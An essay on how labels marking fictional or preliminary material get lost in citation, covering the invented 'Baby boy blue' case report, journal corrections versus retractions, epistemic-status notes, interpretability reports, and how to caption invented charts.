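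The problem came to light because of "Baby boy blue", a 2010 article by Gideon Koren and Michael Rieder. It describes a baby with signs of opioid exposure, supposedly through the milk of his mother, who was taking a painkiller containing codeine. In January 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that one of its authors had admitted the case was made up.

Koren had argued for years that codeine could kill breastfed babies, based on a death he reported in *The Lancet* in 2006. David Juurlink, a professor of medicine at the University of Toronto, and other researchers later found the doses in that report pharmacologically unlikely. The autopsy data and other evidence suggest that somebody gave the baby the drug directly. Journals have since retracted two further articles about the same death. The only other published case of this kind that Juurlink knows of describes a fictional baby.

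### Whether anyone cited the patients as real

Retraction Watch looked up all 138 articles in the Semantic Scholar database and found that 61 had been cited at least once, with 218 citations in total. These counts don't show how many of the citing authors thought the patients were real, since an author could cite an article just for its national statistics. Robinson said that almost all the cases were about well-recognised conditions, for which nobody would cite a single case report. Robinson may be right about the cases, but people did cite the articles for something. According to Juurlink, authors did cite "Baby boy blue" as an actual clinical observation. So there is good reason to think that people cited at least one invented patient as real, but there is no figure for how often this happened.

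Some news coverage made the damage sound larger than the evidence showed. Investigative Journalism Bureau's *'Deeply troubling': Pediatric journal's fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies* found at least 117 citations of the articles in peer-reviewed publications, and at least 2,194 citations of those publications. But its opening sentence counts over 2,000 papers that cited the fictional cases or drew on them. A paper that cited one of the peer-reviewed publications may have done so for something unrelated to the fictional cases. The citation paths that Greenberg counted in the muscle-disease literature multiplied in the same way.

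The bureau also reports that "Baby boy blue" caused years of warnings against codeine during breastfeeding. It may have contributed, but Koren's *Lancet* report had appeared four years earlier, and the bureau gives no evidence that separates their effects.

### Correction or retraction

A correction leaves an article in place and attaches a notice to it, while a retraction withdraws the article's findings. The journal used the same correction for all 138 articles, but Juurlink thinks it should have retracted "Baby boy blue".

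He has a strong case. In an article about congenital syphilis, the disease and the statistics are real even if the patient is not, so a notice is enough. In "Baby boy blue", the patient was evidence for a disputed claim. A notice that he was fictional doesn't warn readers that the explanation based on him has also lost its support. Retraction Watch's *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026) describes a third course, in which *The Lancet* added an expression of concern to the 2006 report, a notice that warns readers without withdrawing anything.

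The blanket correction also created at least one new error. It states that every vignette in the series describes a fictional case, but Farah Abdulsatar, a paediatrician in Ontario, had written about a real patient. She had already published the case in another journal and gave the reference. She says the editor accepted that the journal was at fault for overlooking this but said that correcting the correction "would be difficult". Abdulsatar wants the journal to check the articles one by one, which is much more work than asking each author to label their case before publication.

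Labels added late also don't reach people who already have a copy. When Retraction Watch checked, the versions in PubMed Central, a public archive of medical papers, had no warning. The society has since added a linked note to each article and says it had to do this to attach the disclaimer to the entries in searchable databases. Doctors who read an article in 2010 have no reason to look it up again, which was also the problem with the correction to Sanderson's video.

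### Notices at the top of a page

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes short reports on work in progress. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) opens with a notice asking readers to treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. *Circuits Updates August 2024* (2024) has the same wording. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which took the idea from Anthropic, describes its short reports as work that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper".

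A comparison with a lab meeting is easy to understand and lets researchers publish small or negative results that they would otherwise keep to themselves. But Anthropic's notice appears only once and covers everything below it. In the June update, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe a sparse autoencoder trained on the average of a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation, rather than on each token separately. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. The notice isn't repeated beside that number, so a writer who copies only that sentence omits it.

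The writer could also leave out a less flattering result. When the judge used the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with the new autoencoder and 95 percent with an ordinary one. Both tests used autoencoders for one fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. A general notice that results are preliminary can't replace these details.

Writers on some internet forums begin their posts with an "epistemic status". *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a short disclaimer about how confident the author is and what tests the idea has passed. It recommends mentioning possible biases, qualifications, the hours spent on the work and who gave feedback. Of its examples, "I spent 40 hours researching this" is much more informative than "Divine revelation".

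The practice can contribute to citation drift because people can quote a post's sentences without its status note. One of the sample statuses reads, "I removed most weasel words for clarity, but that doesn't mean I'm very confident." If the author had left the hedges in the sentences, anyone quoting them would have had to remove the hedges deliberately. The explainer itself warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions despite such a note, and advises uncertain authors to repeat their doubts in the body.

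On the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2018) proposed a standard menu of status labels for posts in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, with "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" and "Authoritative" as the likely options. A commenter called quanticle supported fixed categories because readers could compare and filter posts by them. According to quanticle, Gwern, who later collected the tank stories, had used a ranked list of probability words adapted from US intelligence reports, but other writers began writing the status as free text and then used it for jokes. Another commenter objected that a menu forces authors to choose an option that is slightly wrong. Raemon also noted that posts copied from authors' own blogs would arrive without a status unless somebody added one. When someone asked, Raemon had not yet checked whether the proposed labels fitted existing posts.

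### Colours, boxes and lists of assumptions

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* marks citations of peer-reviewed papers and books in orange, and citations of preprints, blog posts and other work without formal peer review in green. It cautions that green does not automatically mean lower quality, and encourages readers to check whether a work has since been published. This is useful because much of the field's important research appears on company websites.

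The colours show whether a work has been through review, not whether anyone measured the claim. Under these rules, Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet would be green because the company published them on its own site, and a purely illustrative chart in a peer-reviewed article would be orange. The colours also disappear when someone copies the text without formatting or prints it in black and white.

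The survey uses coloured boxes to mark different kinds of material. Red boxes contain warnings about limitations, failure modes and common misconceptions, and boxing these separately makes them hard to skip. Green boxes contain examples, which the survey's key defines as "concrete illustrations, worked examples, or case studies", so an invented example and a real experiment could appear in identical boxes. Dividing the green boxes into two types would fix this and take almost no work.

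Lin and Liu propose a stricter rule for papers that make causal claims. Suppose researchers patch a component and the model's answer changes. To conclude that the model normally uses that component for the task, they have to assume that the patch did not switch on some other, dormant pathway. Lin and Liu want authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the reasoning that supports a causal claim.
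3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or describe what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

The first two requirements are probably the most valuable for preventing drift, because many people read and quote only the abstract. Lin and Liu apply their rule to Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects. One listed assumption would be that the circuit contains all the pathways the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues had tested this and found that it did not, so under the rule that result would have appeared next to the claim it limits.

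Lin and Liu's evidence that such a rule is needed is weaker than it looks. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on these assumptions, but the people who classified them saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found one in the main text. A separate check covered the main text of ten papers. None had a dedicated section, though six discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu did not choose the ten at random and do not use them to estimate how common the problem is.

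They say in the body of their paper that the 30-paper check covered only abstracts. But an early figure and its caption give "0/30 papers" without that limit, so anyone who copies the figure will pass on a claim about whole papers.

Two raters also agreed only weakly (0.26 out of 1) on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that current papers state their assumptions unclearly. The weak agreement could equally mean that the raters' categories were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little to judge.

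Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with standard phrases, and they want reviewers to watch for this. The templates they supply for authors to copy could make it more likely. Authors could also avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language, which would often be an improvement. The rule does not apply to invented numbers or notional charts, because these support no causal claim.

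### Labels that people drop

One objection to labeling illustrations is that labels don't work. Later authors left out the word "notional" that Gunning wrote on DARPA's chart, Ribeiro and colleagues' statement that they had trained a bad classifier "intentionally", and Mikolov and colleagues' mention that their search excluded the input words.

These examples can't show how often labels fail, because people write about a label only when somebody has dropped it. *Discover* kept ESO's "artist's impression" label, which would normally go unremarked. Researchers could measure a label's effect by giving writers the same invented chart with the label in different places, asking for a summary, and counting how many mention that the data are invented. ESO, the forums and the survey don't report testing their labels this way.

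A label that later citations drop still helps anyone who goes back to the source. A reader who opens Gunning's slides can see in seconds that the chart is notional. Readers of "Baby boy blue" could not have learned from the article that the baby was fictional, which came out only when one of its authors admitted it about fifteen years later. Without labels, even people who check their sources will repeat the error.

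The place of the label also matters. Gunning and Aha's label was in the text of their article but not in the figure. A label inside the image stays with it when it is copied, unless someone crops or redraws it. An author can also use the text to explain what is invented and why, which would take up too much room on a chart.

### A caption for an invented chart

Suppose a textbook author wants to explain diminishing returns with a curve. The horizontal axis shows the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder, and the vertical axis shows the share of a model's features that it recovers. The author has no data and draws a line that rises steeply and then flattens. A weak caption would be:

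> Figure 3. Feature recovery levels off as dictionary size increases (illustrative).

The main clause is worded as a finding, and the only warning is in brackets at the end, where an editor might cut it. "Illustrative" is also ambiguous, because scientists use it for typical examples of real data as well. If the axes have numbers, someone may eventually report that an autoencoder with four million entries recovers 68 percent of a model's features.

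In the strong form, the words "INVENTED DATA" run across the plot itself, and the caption reads:

> Figure 3 (invented data). The author drew this curve to explain diminishing returns. It does not come from a trained autoencoder and is not evidence that recovery levels off in any model. Credit: Invented data, A. Author.

The axes run from "smaller" to "larger" and from "fewer" to "more", so there are no values to quote. If the lesson includes a calculation, the author can use round numbers and add "invented" to the axis titles, as Gunning did with "notional". The credit repeats the label for the same reason that NASA's credit begins with "Artwork".

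| What a later author copies | Warning left in the weak form | Warning left in the strong form |
|---|---|---|
| The figure and its caption | "Illustrative" | The full explanation |
| The figure and its credit | None | "Invented data", twice |
| The figure alone | None | "Invented data" |
| The first sentence of the caption | "Illustrative", if the brackets stay | "Invented data" |
| The shape of the curve, redrawn | None | None |

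A textbook with forty charts of invented data could give the full explanation once, in the introduction, and keep the captions short. Each chart should still be labeled "Invented data" on the image itself, because people usually copy one figure at a time.
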